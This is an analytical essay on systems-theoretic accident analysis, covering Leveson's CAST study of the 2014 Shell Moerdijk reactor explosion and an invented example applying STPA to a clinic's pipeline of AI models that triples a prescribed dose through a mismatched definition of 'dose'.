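A control structure that works on the first day may not work ten years later. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in a 1997 paper on which Leveson relies heavily. He wrote that "the normal efforts of many actors" to be more productive and less costly often prepare the way for an accident. Each person adjusts their own work to save time or money, and each adjustment seems safe to the person making it, but nobody sees the combined effect. The organisation moves towards the boundary of safe operation until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour is enough to cross it. Rasmussen argued that if that trigger were removed, another would probably cause the accident later.

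On this account, defences decay through drift rather than bad luck. People are searching for cheaper ways to work, so the direction of the drift is predictable, and in principle someone can watch for it and resist it. Snook's practical drift, in which crews over northern Iraq gradually departed from procedure, is a similar process.

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung had also drawn a hierarchy running from government down to the workplace. Leveson built on it by including engineering design, which they had treated as an outside input. They had described what happened at each level as chains of events, and she replaced these with control loops all the way down to the equipment.

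Drift is hardest to resist when nobody knows where the boundary is, as happened at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

### CAST on the Shell Moerdijk explosion

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to an accident that has happened. STPA applies the same ideas to accidents that have not happened yet. In CAST, the analyst names the hazards and safety constraints, draws the control structure as it stood at the time, and lists the events. The analyst then examines the physical equipment and each controller above it in turn, asking what the controller was responsible for, which of its actions or omissions were unsafe, and why they made sense at the time. Finally, the analyst considers influences that affect several levels, such as safety culture and gradual change, and then makes recommendations.

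Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies the method to an explosion on 3 June 2014, using the Dutch Safety Board's report. The unit that exploded had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Staff had just replaced the pellets, as they did every three or four years, and were restarting the unit. They had to soak the pellets in ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, and warm them before letting in hydrogen, but the unit exploded before they reached the hydrogen step.

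| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The panel operator starts to circulate ethylbenzene |
| 20:56 | After about 45 minutes of stable flow, he decides to begin heating |
| 21:00 | The flow to reactor 2 becomes unstable, and the temperature rises more slowly than he expects |
| 21:28 | He increases the heating |
| 22:16 | A protection system closes the outlet for gas |
| 22:47 | The pressure begins to climb steeply from its normal 7 bar |
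| 22:48 | A temperature alarm sounds, and 23 seconds later reactor 2 explodes |

**The equipment.** One hazard was an explosion, and the matching constraint was that no reaction may run out of control. In the last hour, the flow of ethylbenzene to reactor 2 should have been steady at about 22 tonnes an hour, but it twice fell almost to zero. The flow of nitrogen, which helped spread the liquid over the catalyst pellets, was also too low, so parts of the catalyst dried out. Ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets and gave off heat. The liquid carried the heat away where the pellets were wet, but heat built up in the dry zones until it started a second reaction, with copper oxide, that released gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

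The gas should have gone to a flare, a tower that burns off waste gas. However, the liquid in a separation vessel had risen above its limit, and a protection system had closed the outlet the gas needed, to keep flammable liquid out of the flare. The protection system worked as its designers intended, but it trapped the gas. The designers had sized the relief valves for much slower increases in pressure. Within about two minutes the pressure exceeded what the reactor could bear, at least 93 bar. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and burning pellets injured two workers.

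Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. This is less certain because the Safety Board could not find out why the outlet did not reset and stayed shut after it closed for the second time that evening. It had reopened after the first closure. If the specification called for an automatic reset, a part did not work as specified, and this was not purely a component interaction accident. Leveson's account doesn't settle this, because she attributes the first reset to the control system in one place and to someone reopening the outlet by hand in another.

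**The operators.** With hindsight, the operators did many things wrong. They began heating too soon, added heat when the temperature was about to rise out of control, did not respond to alarms and left the outlet closed. An analyst using CAST examines what they believed at the time. The panel operator and his team leader had run the unit before but had never restarted it after a change of catalyst. The designers had specified warming it by 30°C an hour, but the work instructions omitted this figure, so the two men and a process engineer agreed on 50°C an hour. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. Flows and pressures had fluctuated during earlier restarts, and alarms were common, so the fluctuations and alarms seemed normal. The automatic control system gave little help because its designers had configured it for normal production.

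The operators also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so they saw heating as a harmless preparatory step. Given that belief, it was reasonable to add heat when the reactor seemed slow to warm. Shell taught its operators to stabilise, slow down and stop a process that went outside its limits, but the instructions omitted some critical limits and misstated others.

**Management and the catalyst.** Everyone at Shell, including the designers, shared the belief about ethylbenzene, which went back to 1977 studies that had found the catalyst of that time inert. Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly for normal production and not under restart conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, and the pellets then contained considerably more hexavalent chromium. The safety sheet listed the new composition but did not mark it as changed. When Shell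 assessed the risks of this catalyst in 2014, it assumed the properties were unchanged and did no laboratory tests.

The company did receive feedback that might have corrected the belief. In 2010 a reactor of the same design at Nanhai, in China, overheated by many hundreds of degrees during the same heating phase. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak, and the company kept its belief.

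The work instructions had weakened in a different way. Operators wrote them, basing the 2014 version on the 2011 version, which was based on the one from 2007. They did not use the designers' manual because they found it too hard to understand. Over the years the instructions lost steps and limits that nobody had thought critical, and nobody assessed the risk of leaving them out. This looks like drift, but there is no clear evidence of the pressure to cut costs that Rasmussen emphasised. Leveson asks whether people left the steps and limits out deliberately or lost them in copying.

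Dutch law required Shell to analyse ten accident scenarios for each plant. None of Shell's ten involved this unit, because the company considered an explosion there so unlikely. The regulators found nothing wrong with Shell's risk assessments. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) explains that the regulators relied on companies to find their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators had limited resources. At annual inspections they checked that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks. They let pass some conduct that they could have treated as violations, and did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system. They therefore received feedback mostly about documents and little about how the plant ran.

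### What CAST adds to the official report

Nearly all the facts in Leveson's analysis come from the Dutch Safety Board, which she praises for going well beyond a list of failures. Using CAST, she arranges those facts by controller and adds a reason for each unsafe action where the Board's report supplies one, or a question where it does not. She asks why managers assigned two people who had never done this kind of restart, who reviewed the instructions, and why the unit had no emergency stop button. An investigator who used CAST from the beginning could have put these questions to the people concerned, but by 2017 Leveson could only record them.

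Leveson also recommends changes beyond this reactor. Shell, like much of the industry, measured safety mainly by counting leaks, and the number of leaks had been falling. She proposes checking instead whether the assumptions behind the safety analysis still hold, such as those about the catalyst's composition. This check could have shown in 2011 that the tests no longer applied to the pellets in use.

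The control structure is a weak point in the analysis. Leveson did not know how Shell divided responsibilities, so she assumed a typical arrangement, which she says "almost surely does not match" the real one. She thinks this matters little, because someone should have held each responsibility. That is a fair defense of her recommendations, but it is less convincing for her explanation of what happened, because a chart of assumed duties cannot show who lacked which information.

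Leveson did this work for an exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which volunteers tried accident analysis methods on past accidents. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) reproduces a comment that CAST had raised many questions about Moerdijk that the official report left unanswered. Leveson took part in the exercise, so the comment is not independent evidence. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2017) likewise reports that, for a fire and explosion at a British fuel depot in 2005, CAST gave insights that the official reports had not highlighted. But an analyst who starts from a finished report will almost inevitably add to it. A fairer test would give the same raw evidence to two groups of investigators, only one of which used CAST.

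### Whether the model fits everything

The most serious objection to STAMP is that an analyst can describe any accident as inadequate control once it has happened. Leveson comes close to saying this herself when she writes, in her analysis of Moerdijk, that every accident has the same root cause, which is that the control structure was inadequate to prevent the loss. If the purpose of a control structure is to prevent losses, and it includes everything from valves to workplace culture, this is true by definition and no accident could count against it. The Black Hawk shootdown shows how little a good fit proves, because STAMP fits the case, but so does Snook's explanation of it as a normal accident without failures.

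Leveson can reply that the general statement was never meant as a prediction. Her 2004 paper puts forward the hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, and a method, such as a fault tree, can be useful without being true or false. Particular findings within an analysis can still be wrong. If the screens at Moerdijk had in fact displayed the rate of heating, part of the explanation of the operators' actions would be wrong. This reply seems right, but it means that "control was inadequate" is never a finding, only the heading under which an analyst lists findings. The case for STAMP then depends on whether those findings are better than the ones other methods produce. Analyses done before an accident test this much more strictly, because the analyst doesn't know the outcome.

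A related problem is that CAST produces long lists of flaws without showing which ones mattered. The flows at Moerdijk had also been unstable in earlier restarts, when operators controlled them by hand, and those restarts did not destroy the reactor. Perrow's warning about hindsight applies to such lists. Leveson reports that a finished STAMP model made it easy to rank recommendations by importance, but that ranking is still the analyst's judgement. Comparison with uneventful restarts would be a better guide.

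Analysts may also differ in what they find. Hollnagel and Macleod (2019), in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, argue that finding the cause of an accident is more a social process than a logical one and can never be entirely free of bias. Their argument is about accident analysis in general, but Leveson's two accounts of Moerdijk suggest that it applies to STAMP too. In 2017 she reported that Shell had tested the new catalyst, though not for restarts. In 2026 she writes that no further testing was done after the original studies. She also treated the missing second reset as an open question in 2017, but in 2026 she lists it among the consequences of a decision about how to configure the control system. The later account is a short summary and may simply be less careful, but it replaces a gap in the evidence with a design decision, which is the sort of cause that STAMP leads an analyst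 to expect.

Leveson argues that STAMP addresses bias by helping to separate facts from interpretations and by not forcing the analyst to choose among explanations. Her analysis of the Cali accident includes all seven explanations of the "R", each at the level of the control structure where it belongs. Two analysts therefore no longer have to argue about which explanation is the real one, but they can still draw the control structure differently or disagree about why a manager made a decision. The European exercise asked its volunteers to judge whether other analysts would reach much the same result with each method, but no two teams completed an analysis of the same accident, so they had nothing to compare.

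## Drawing the control structure of an AI pipeline

Analysts ideally use STPA while a design is still easy to change. In step 1 they decide what they want to prevent, and in step 2 they draw the control structure. In steps 3 and 4 they use that drawing to search for unsafe commands and their causes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the rules for each step.

### An invented clinic

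In this invented example, a clinic uses four AI models to turn a consultation into a prescription. A transcriber writes down what the doctor and patient say. An extractor picks out the drug, the dose and how many times a day to take it, and stores them in a record. An order writer turns the record into an order for the dispensary, and a checker compares the order with the record. If the fields match, the checker approves the order, and a machine packs the medicine and prints the directions. If they don't match, the checker flags the order for a pharmacist, who sees only flagged orders. The doctor never sees the finished order.

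One day a doctor prescribes 300 mg of a drug a day in three equal portions, which is 100 mg each time. The extractor's specification defines "dose" as the daily total, so the extractor records a dose of 300 mg, three times a day. The order writer's specification defines "dose" as the amount the patient takes each time, so the order tells the patient to take 300 mg three times a day:

300 mg × 3 = 900 mg a day

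This is three times what the doctor prescribed. The checker finds the same drug and the same numbers, 300 and 3, in both places, and approves the order. Every component has met its specification, so if the patient is harmed, this is a component interaction accident.

If a doctor prescribes D milligrams a day in n portions, the order comes to n × D. The order is correct for a drug taken once a day, but doubled for one taken twice a day and quadrupled for one taken four times a day. Testing the whole pipeline only on once-a-day prescriptions would not reveal the error. The checker approves all of these orders because the order writer copies the number from the record, so the checker's approval is not evidence that the amount is right.

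### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Leveson and Thomas begin with the stakeholders. Analysts ask what each group values and restate each value as a loss. For the clinic, a short list might be:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: Patients go without treatment.
- L-3: Private medical information leaks.

A loss should not name a component or a cause, such as "checker error", because that would narrow the search before it has begun.

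The same procedure works for harms that safety engineers have not traditionally studied. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and gives the reason in its email to colleagues. Reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak private information.

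The next task is to write the hazards. Leveson and Thomas give a formula for them:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

A hazard must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something the designers want to prevent. "The extractor records the daily total" fails the first test because it describes one component and is a possible cause of a hazard. "The patient has weak kidneys" also fails the first test because it describes the environment, which the clinic doesn't control. "A patient takes medicine" could lead to a loss, but it fails the third test because it is the purpose of the system, just as flying is the purpose of an aircraft.

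Analysts derive constraints almost mechanically by inverting each hazard into a condition the system must satisfy. They can also add constraints of the form "if the hazard occurs, then ..." to limit the damage.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The clinic supplies medicine with directions for more or less, each time or per day, than the doctor prescribed [L-1] | SC-1: The directions must give the amount the doctor prescribed, both each time and per day [H-1] |
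| H-2: The clinic supplies a patient with a drug that the doctor did not prescribe for that patient [L-1] | SC-2: The clinic must supply each patient only with drugs prescribed for that patient [H-2] |
| H-3: The clinic supplies a prescribed medicine too late to help, or not at all [L-1, L-2] | SC-3: The clinic must supply each prescribed medicine while it can still help [H-3] |
| H-4: The clinic discloses a patient's information to someone with no right to it [L-3] | SC-4: The clinic must disclose a patient's information only to people with a right to it [H-4] |
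| H-1, once it has occurred | SC-5: If the directions give a different amount, the clinic must detect this and act in time to prevent or limit injury [H-1] |

The tripled prescription violates SC-1. It may do no harm if the drug is mild and the patient is healthy, but H-1 is still a hazard because the same order could kill someone else. SC-5 doesn't mention a pharmacist or a second checker because Leveson and Thomas keep solutions out of the constraints. Naming a solution this early makes it easy to overlook a better one.

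H-1 needs precise wording. Leveson and Thomas warn against vague words such as "unsafe", which leave open what the unsafe condition is. Their own list of hazards for radiation therapy includes "wrong dose", which they define as wrong in amount, location or timing. If the clinic's hazard were just "wrong dose", it would be as ambiguous as the pipeline, and the engineers for the extractor and the order writer could both approve it while meaning different things. If it includes "each time or per day", someone has to ask which of the two the field contains. A careful team might find the flaw at this point, before drawing anything.

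H-1 is also defined by comparing the directions with what the doctor prescribed, so it doesn't cover a doctor who prescribes too much. Analysts should write down the assumption that the prescription is right, and a fuller analysis would add a hazard for cases where it isn't.

Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) found far more in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where they used the language model GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of stakeholders and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Some of the 50 are useful and unexpected, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others break the handbook's rules. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing solution,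 not a dangerous state. A language model makes it easy to generate many candidate hazards, but someone still has to apply the three tests to them.

### Step 2: from data flow to control

Software engineers would normally draw the clinic's pipeline as a data-flow diagram:

```
consultation → transcriber → extractor → order writer → checker → dispensary → patient
```

A second arrow would run from the extractor's record to the checker, with a branch from the checker to the pharmacist. Each arrow shows information passing from one box to the next.

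In a control structure, control actions point down, feedback points up, and sideways arrows carry other information. To convert a data-flow diagram into a control structure, the analyst has to decide which of these each arrow represents.

One model's output can trigger the next model without being a command to it. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) comes close to treating every hand-off as a command in its analysis of a system that answers questions about long military planning orders. Its 17 unsafe control actions include "Embedding model provides incorrect vector representation" and "LLM provides non-factual response". Such a list helps engineers decide what to test in each component. For the clinic, the matching entry would be "extractor provides incorrect dose", but an engineer who checked the dose against the extractor's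 specification would find it correct.

Leveson and Thomas use a stricter test for control. A controller makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually supervises what is below it, and has authority over it. Triggering a response is not enough, because a high temperature reading can make a controller turn on a fan without the thermometer controlling anything.

By this test the transcriber is a sensor, because it reports what the doctor said and issues no commands. The extractor is also a sensor, because it has no authority over the order writer, although what it enters under "dose" determines the information available to the rest of the pipeline. The order writer is a controller, because its order determines what medicine the patient's printed directions specify. The checker is also a controller, because its approval or flag determines whether the dispensary acts on the order. The controlled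 process is the dispensing of medicine and, through the printed directions, the patient's treatment.

All four models are also controlled processes, because an orchestrating program starts and stops them and engineers write their instructions. This double role is common in control structures, as when the automation in an aircraft controls the brakes and takes commands from the pilots.

Leveson and Thomas usually leave sensors out of the first drawing and add them in step 4. An analyst of this pipeline would do better to include them from the start, because two of its four models are sensors, and one of those sensors accounts for half of the problem.

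Other analyses assign the role of controller differently. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. Its controllers are the model, the layer that validates the model's output, the program that takes votes among answers, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* treats both the clinician and the diagnostic software as controllers. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) treated only the staff as controllers. Their hospital was introducing a treatment that ran across software from several vendors. They drew control actions, feedback and the flow of treatment data between programs with different kinds of arrow. They counted 119 control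 actions, and many of the unsafe ones involved moving information from one system to another.

Counting only people as controllers works for a hospital where staff operate each program. In the invented clinic, nobody acts between the consultation and the dispensary unless the checker raises a flag, so a drawing with only human controllers would show no controller for the orders the checker approves. The drawing needs something in that position, whether or not a learned model fits the role of controller.

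A mistake here rarely ruins the analysis. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will overlook it in step 3, but Leveson and Thomas point out that the analyst should find the same problem in step 4, which covers missing and late feedback.

### The levels above the models

A data-flow diagram stops at the edge of the software. The control structure continues upward to whoever can change the software. Hong and colleagues, for instance, include the data scientists who choose the model's version and edit its instructions. In the clinic, the main line of authority is:

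```
Clinic management
    ↓ policy, budget, staffing       ↑ monthly figures
Engineering team
    ↓ instructions, field names      ↑ error logs, test results
Orchestrating program
    ↓ start, retry, stop             ↑ outputs, error codes
Order writer and checker
    ↓ orders, approvals              ↑ nothing
Dispensary and patient
```

The diagram places the model supplier, an outside company, beside the engineering team because both can change how the models behave. Each model is drawn as a single box. According to the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), all the studies it covered also drew whole components as single boxes. This level of detail is enough here because the conflict is between two boxes, but it would not help explain why a model misheard a word.

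Leveson and Thomas fill in the details in a fixed order. The analyst derives each controller's responsibilities from the safety constraints, and its control actions from those responsibilities. The analyst then works out what the controller must know to choose those actions well (its process model) and what information would keep that knowledge accurate (its feedback). In their aircraft example, a brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must know when the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs the wheel speed.

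For a system that already exists, the analyst writes down what each controller actually has and compares it with what it needs. The clinic's documents and staff might give this:

| Controller | Responsibilities | Control actions | Feedback and other information | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic management | Keep prescribing lawful and within budget | Policy, budget, staffing, supplier's contract | Monthly counts of orders and flags; patients' complaints | Few flags mean few errors |
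| Model supplier | Maintain models for all its customers | New versions, withdrawal of old ones | Usage figures, customers' fault reports | General picture of use; nothing about this clinic's fields |
| Engineering team | Make each model meet its specification | Instructions, field names, choice of version | Error logs; test results for each model | Every model passes its tests |
| Orchestrating program | Run the models in order and pass on complete outputs | Start, retry, stop | Outputs and error codes | Which steps have finished |
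| Doctor | Choose the treatment | Spoken prescription | What the patient reports at a consultation | The order will match what was said |
| Order writer | Turn each record into an order | Order with an amount and times | The record; nothing from the dispensary or patient | "Dose" is the amount each time |
| Checker | Approve orders that match the record and flag the rest | Approve, flag | The record and the order; nothing after approval | Whether the fields match |
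| Pharmacist | Resolve flagged orders | Correct, approve or reject a flagged order | Flagged orders only | Orders without a flag are sound |

### Nobody is responsible for the meaning of "dose"

Hong and colleagues say that each constraint the team means to enforce should have at least one controller. SC-1 requires the directions to match what the doctor prescribed, but no row of the table includes that duty. The checker only compares the order with the record. The engineering team makes each model meet its own specification, but nobody is responsible for making the specifications agree. The orchestrating program confirms that the "dose" field contains a number and passes it on, and the supplier does not know the field exists.

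An analyst will find this gap only by recording the responsibilities people actually have. In her analysis of the Moerdijk explosion, Leveson had to assume a typical division of duties. An analyst who did the same here would probably give the engineering team the duty of keeping definitions consistent, and the analysis would then hide a gap that still existed in the clinic. Leveson and Thomas's checklist of duties that a safe organisation needs includes communication "downward, upward, and sideways", where sideways means between the people who build different subsystems. Comparing the table with that checklist would direct the analyst's attention to the two engineers who each defined "dose".

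A good data-flow diagram could also expose the conflict, perhaps sooner. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to avoid vague labels on arrows. If the extractor's output were labeled "mg per day" and the order writer's input "mg each time", anyone could see the mismatch. Doshi and colleagues want tools for AI agents to attach similar labels to their data. A tool might mark an event title as private, for example, so that a separate program can block a forbidden transfer. A label giving the unit and the period would let the orchestrating program stop the order in the same way.

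Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compared a control structure with a data-flow diagram of the same system, a smartphone key that unlocks a car by Bluetooth. Every scenario they found with the control structure had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also produced some that the control structure had missed. They concluded that the data-flow version locates a problem in a particular function, while the control version shows the situation of use in which it arises. The same three people did both analyses, as they acknowledge, and they were looking for security weaknesses, so the result may not carry over to safety. It is still a good reason to keep the data-flow diagram next to the control structure. Labels on data-flow arrows cannot show whose job it was to notice the conflict, or who would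 find out after the medicine had gone out.

### No feedback reaches the checker

The word "nothing" in the drawing marks the second gap. The checker releases orders but receives no information about what happens afterward. A patient who feels ill may complain to the clinic's managers, but they see only monthly totals and can't connect the complaint to a field in a record. Leveson and Thomas list both faults among those a drawing can make obvious: a controller without the feedback it needs, and feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it.

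The pharmacist is the person most likely to recognise 900 mg as too much, but sees an order only if the checker has already found a mismatch. The pharmacist may already have seen an amount three times too high in an order that the checker flagged for a misspelt drug name. If so, the pharmacist corrected that order by hand, but nobody told the engineering team or updated the checker.

One remedy is to send the pharmacist a random sample of approved orders. If the pharmacist reviews one in 20 and always recognises the error, the chance of finding at least one of k affected orders is

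1 − 0.95^k

which first exceeds one half when k is 14. More than a dozen patients could therefore receive too much medicine before the clinic had an even chance of noticing. Sampling would help the clinic meet SC-5, though slowly, and it does nothing for SC-1. The pharmacist's findings would also have to go to the engineering team, because the checker will keep approving the same orders until someone changes its instructions.

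## Finding unsafe control actions and their causes

In step 3 of STPA, analysts take each command in the control structure and ask when it would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas define an *unsafe control action* as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is essential, because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe every time. A controller can cause a hazard in four ways:

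- It does not give the command.
- It gives the command.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

The last of these applies only to commands that have a duration, such as braking.

The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to two of the invented clinic's commands. H-1 is a wrong amount in the directions, H-2 is a drug the doctor did not prescribe for that patient, H-3 is a medicine that comes too late or not at all, and H-4 is a leak of private information.

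| Type | Checker: "approve" | Order writer: "send order" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The checker does not approve an order that matches the doctor's prescription [H-3] | UCA-5: The order writer does not send an order when the doctor has prescribed a medicine [H-3] |
| Given | UCA-2: The checker approves an order when its directions give a different amount from the one the doctor prescribed [H-1]<br>UCA-3: The checker approves an order for a drug the doctor did not prescribe for that patient [H-2] | UCA-6: The order writer sends an order with a larger or smaller amount than the doctor prescribed [H-1]<br>UCA-7: The order writer sends an order under another patient's name [H-2, H-4] |
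| Wrong time or order | UCA-4: The checker approves an order after the medicine could have helped [H-3] | UCA-8: The order writer sends an order before the doctor has finished changing the prescription [H-1, H-2] |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because an approval is a single message | Does not apply, for the same reason |

In the case of the tripled prescription, UCA-6 was followed by UCA-2. The last row would matter if the clinic let one approval cover a year of repeat supplies, because the approval could then stay in force after the doctor stopped the drug.

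Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Without this rule, an analysis of the clinic could miss the accident. An analyst who considered only the checker's own comparison might write "approves an order when the order and the record differ". The order and the record agreed on the day of the tripled prescription, so that entry would not have covered the accident. UCA-2 covers it because it compares the directions with what the doctor prescribed.

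The analyst can't delete UCA-2 just because a pharmacist might notice the mistake. STPA is a worst-case method, and the pharmacist might be busy or never see the order. Even if the pharmacist caught every wrong order, nobody would want the checker to approve them. The analyst turns each entry into a constraint on its controller. UCA-2 becomes the constraint that the checker must not approve an order whose directions give a different amount from the one the doctor prescribed.

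### Contexts as variables and values

The four types don't help an analyst think of contexts, and early users of STPA found them by brainstorming. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, made this more systematic by giving every unsafe control action four elements:

(source controller, type, control action, context)

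UCA-2 then becomes:

(checker, given, approve, amount in directions ≠ amount prescribed)

The type here can only be "given" or "not given". Where possible, Thomas restates timing problems as contexts, which makes them more useful. An engineer can do little with "the space station's robotic arm captures the spacecraft too early", but can write software to prevent "the arm captures the spacecraft while its thrusters are on".

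He then splits the context into variables, each with a set of possible values. A controller needs at least those variables in its process model to avoid an unsafe action, so engineers can quickly test a design by checking for them. UCA-2 depends on how much the doctor prescribed each time and per day. The checker fails the test because it has two fields labelled "dose" and no variable for the period that either number covers.

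A *context table* lists every combination of the variables' values. Suppose the analyst chooses three yes-or-no variables for the checker: whether the order names the right drug, whether it gives the right amount, and whether a pharmacist will see it while the medicine can still help. The table then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts.

| | Right drug? | Right amount? | Pharmacist in time? | Hazard if the checker approves | Hazard if it does not |
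|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | None | H-3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | H-1 | None |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | H-1 | H-3 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | H-2, H-3 | None |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | H-2, H-3 | H-3 |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | H-1, H-2, H-3 | None |
| 8 | No | No | No | H-1, H-2, H-3 | H-3 |

The checker has no safe choice in rows 4, 6 and 8. The clinic could ask its doctors which hazard is worse for each drug, but changing the design would be better. If the doctor saw every order before the patient left, a wrong one could go straight back for correction.

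Thomas found conflicts of this kind in the design of a nuclear plant. A valve on the main steam line can isolate a steam generator when a tube bursts or a pipe leaks, but closing it also removes one means of cooling the reactor. His tables for this valve have 16 rows, one for each combination of four two-valued variables. In the seven rows that combine a burst or leak with too little cooling from other systems, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. After talking to nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have considered these cases for that valve. The existing controllers could close the valve automatically after any rupture, regardless of the state of the other cooling systems. He suggested leaving the valve open in one of the seven cases and closing it in the other six, but wanted specialists to review the choice.

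### Keeping the tables manageable

Context tables grow quickly. With *a* control actions and variables that have v₁, v₂, … vₙ possible values, the number of judgements is

2 × a × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

because the controller can give or withhold each action in each context. For the clinic's two actions and three variables this is 2 × 2 × 8 = 32. For ten actions and ten yes-or-no variables it is 2 × 10 × 1,024 = 20,480, before anyone considers timing. Thomas added columns for commands that come too early or too late, and had to fill in 64 cells for one command to one valve.

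Analysts reduce the work mainly by merging rows. Approving the wrong drug is hazardous whatever the other two variables are, so analysts can merge rows 5 to 8 into one for that action. Withholding approval is hazardous only if no pharmacist will see the order in time. Merging reduces the 16 judgements about "approve" to five. Thomas similarly reduces eight contexts for opening a train's doors to five.

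He also starts with broad variables and divides them later. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, the analyst can begin with "the area about to be irradiated" and later split it into the patient's position and the beam's target. Rules can fill in many rows at once, and software can generate the detailed tables.

The rows are complete only for the variables the analyst has chosen. The clinic's table has no column for whether the dispensary has already filled the same prescription, so it would not show that two correct orders can add up to a double dose. The list of unsafe action types has also changed, although Leveson and Thomas say its four types are provably complete. According to Thomas, early uses of STPA left out commands that last too long, and that type was added in 2011 after his procedure turned up cases nobody had found before.

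### Step 4: why the checker approved the order

In step 4, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a proper one could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas trace an unsafe action to a physical failure of the controller, an unsafe command from another controller, a flawed decision rule, or a process model that is wrong, for example because the controller lacks feedback.

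They warn against listing bare causes such as "wheel speed sensor fails". Such a list is little better than an FMEA, and it hides how causes combine. In one of their scenarios, an aircraft has landed and its wheel speed sensors momentarily read zero while the anti-skid system is working. The automatic brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still moving.

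For the clinic, LS-1 to LS-3 below describe causes of UCA-2, the unsafe approval. In LS-4 and LS-5, the checker acts correctly but a hazard still follows.

| Scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| LS-1, wrong process model: The record gives the daily total as the "dose", and the order gives the same number as the amount to take each time. The checker treats them as the same quantity. | Every amount must carry its unit and the period it covers. |
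| LS-2, missing feedback: The pharmacist has already corrected a tripled amount by hand, but nobody told the engineering team. The checker's instructions stay the same, and it approves the next one. | The pharmacist's corrections must reach the engineering team before the checker approves more orders of that kind. |
| LS-3, flawed decision rule: The clinic first used the pipeline for drugs taken once a day, when "approve if the fields match" let no multiplied doses through. It later added other drugs and kept the rule. | The engineering team must review the rule before the pipeline handles a new kind of prescription. |
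| LS-4, command not carried out: The checker approves a correct order, but the machine has run out of that strength of tablet. The order waits and nobody hears about it. | The dispensary must report any approved order that it cannot fill in time. |
| LS-5, action without a command: The checker flags a wrong order to the pharmacist. The dispensary's program treats ten minutes without a reply as approval, and the machine packs the medicine. | The dispensary must act only on an explicit approval. |

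LS-1 to LS-3 could all be true of the same accident, but they lead to different repairs. Testing the checker alone would not reveal LS-4 or LS-5, because the checker decides correctly in both.

Thomas uses context tables to narrow this search, because often only one direction of error is dangerous. If a train's door controller wrongly registers the train as at a platform, it may open the doors where there is none. The opposite error keeps the doors shut, which is dangerous mainly when someone is caught in them. Designers can therefore make the controller default to "no platform" whenever the signal is missing or corrupt. The checker could likewise treat any amount without a stated period as a mismatch, provided a pharmacist is there to handle the flags.

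### Ranking the fixes

Hong and colleagues looked for controls for their hiking app by considering designs that would prevent a hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the loss. This is also a sensible order of preference, although cost matters too.

For the clinic, one shared definition of "dose" comes first. The record and the order could both have separate fields for the amount each time, the number of times a day and the daily total. The orchestrating program could then check that

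amount each time × times a day = daily total

and stop any order that fails. The tripled order would fail, because 300 × 3 is 900 and the doctor's daily total was 300. The two models would no longer have an ambiguous field to disagree about, so H-1 could not arise in this way. It could still arise in others, for example if the transcriber heard "thirty" as "thirteen".

A better checker ranks lower because it only detects the error and does not prevent it. Suppose the clinic let the checker read the transcript, and it then caught 95 per cent of multiplied doses. If the order writer produced 40 of these a month, about two would still reach patients. Telephoning patients the next day ranks lower still, since some would already have taken too much. Supplying just a few days' medicine at first would only limit the overdose.

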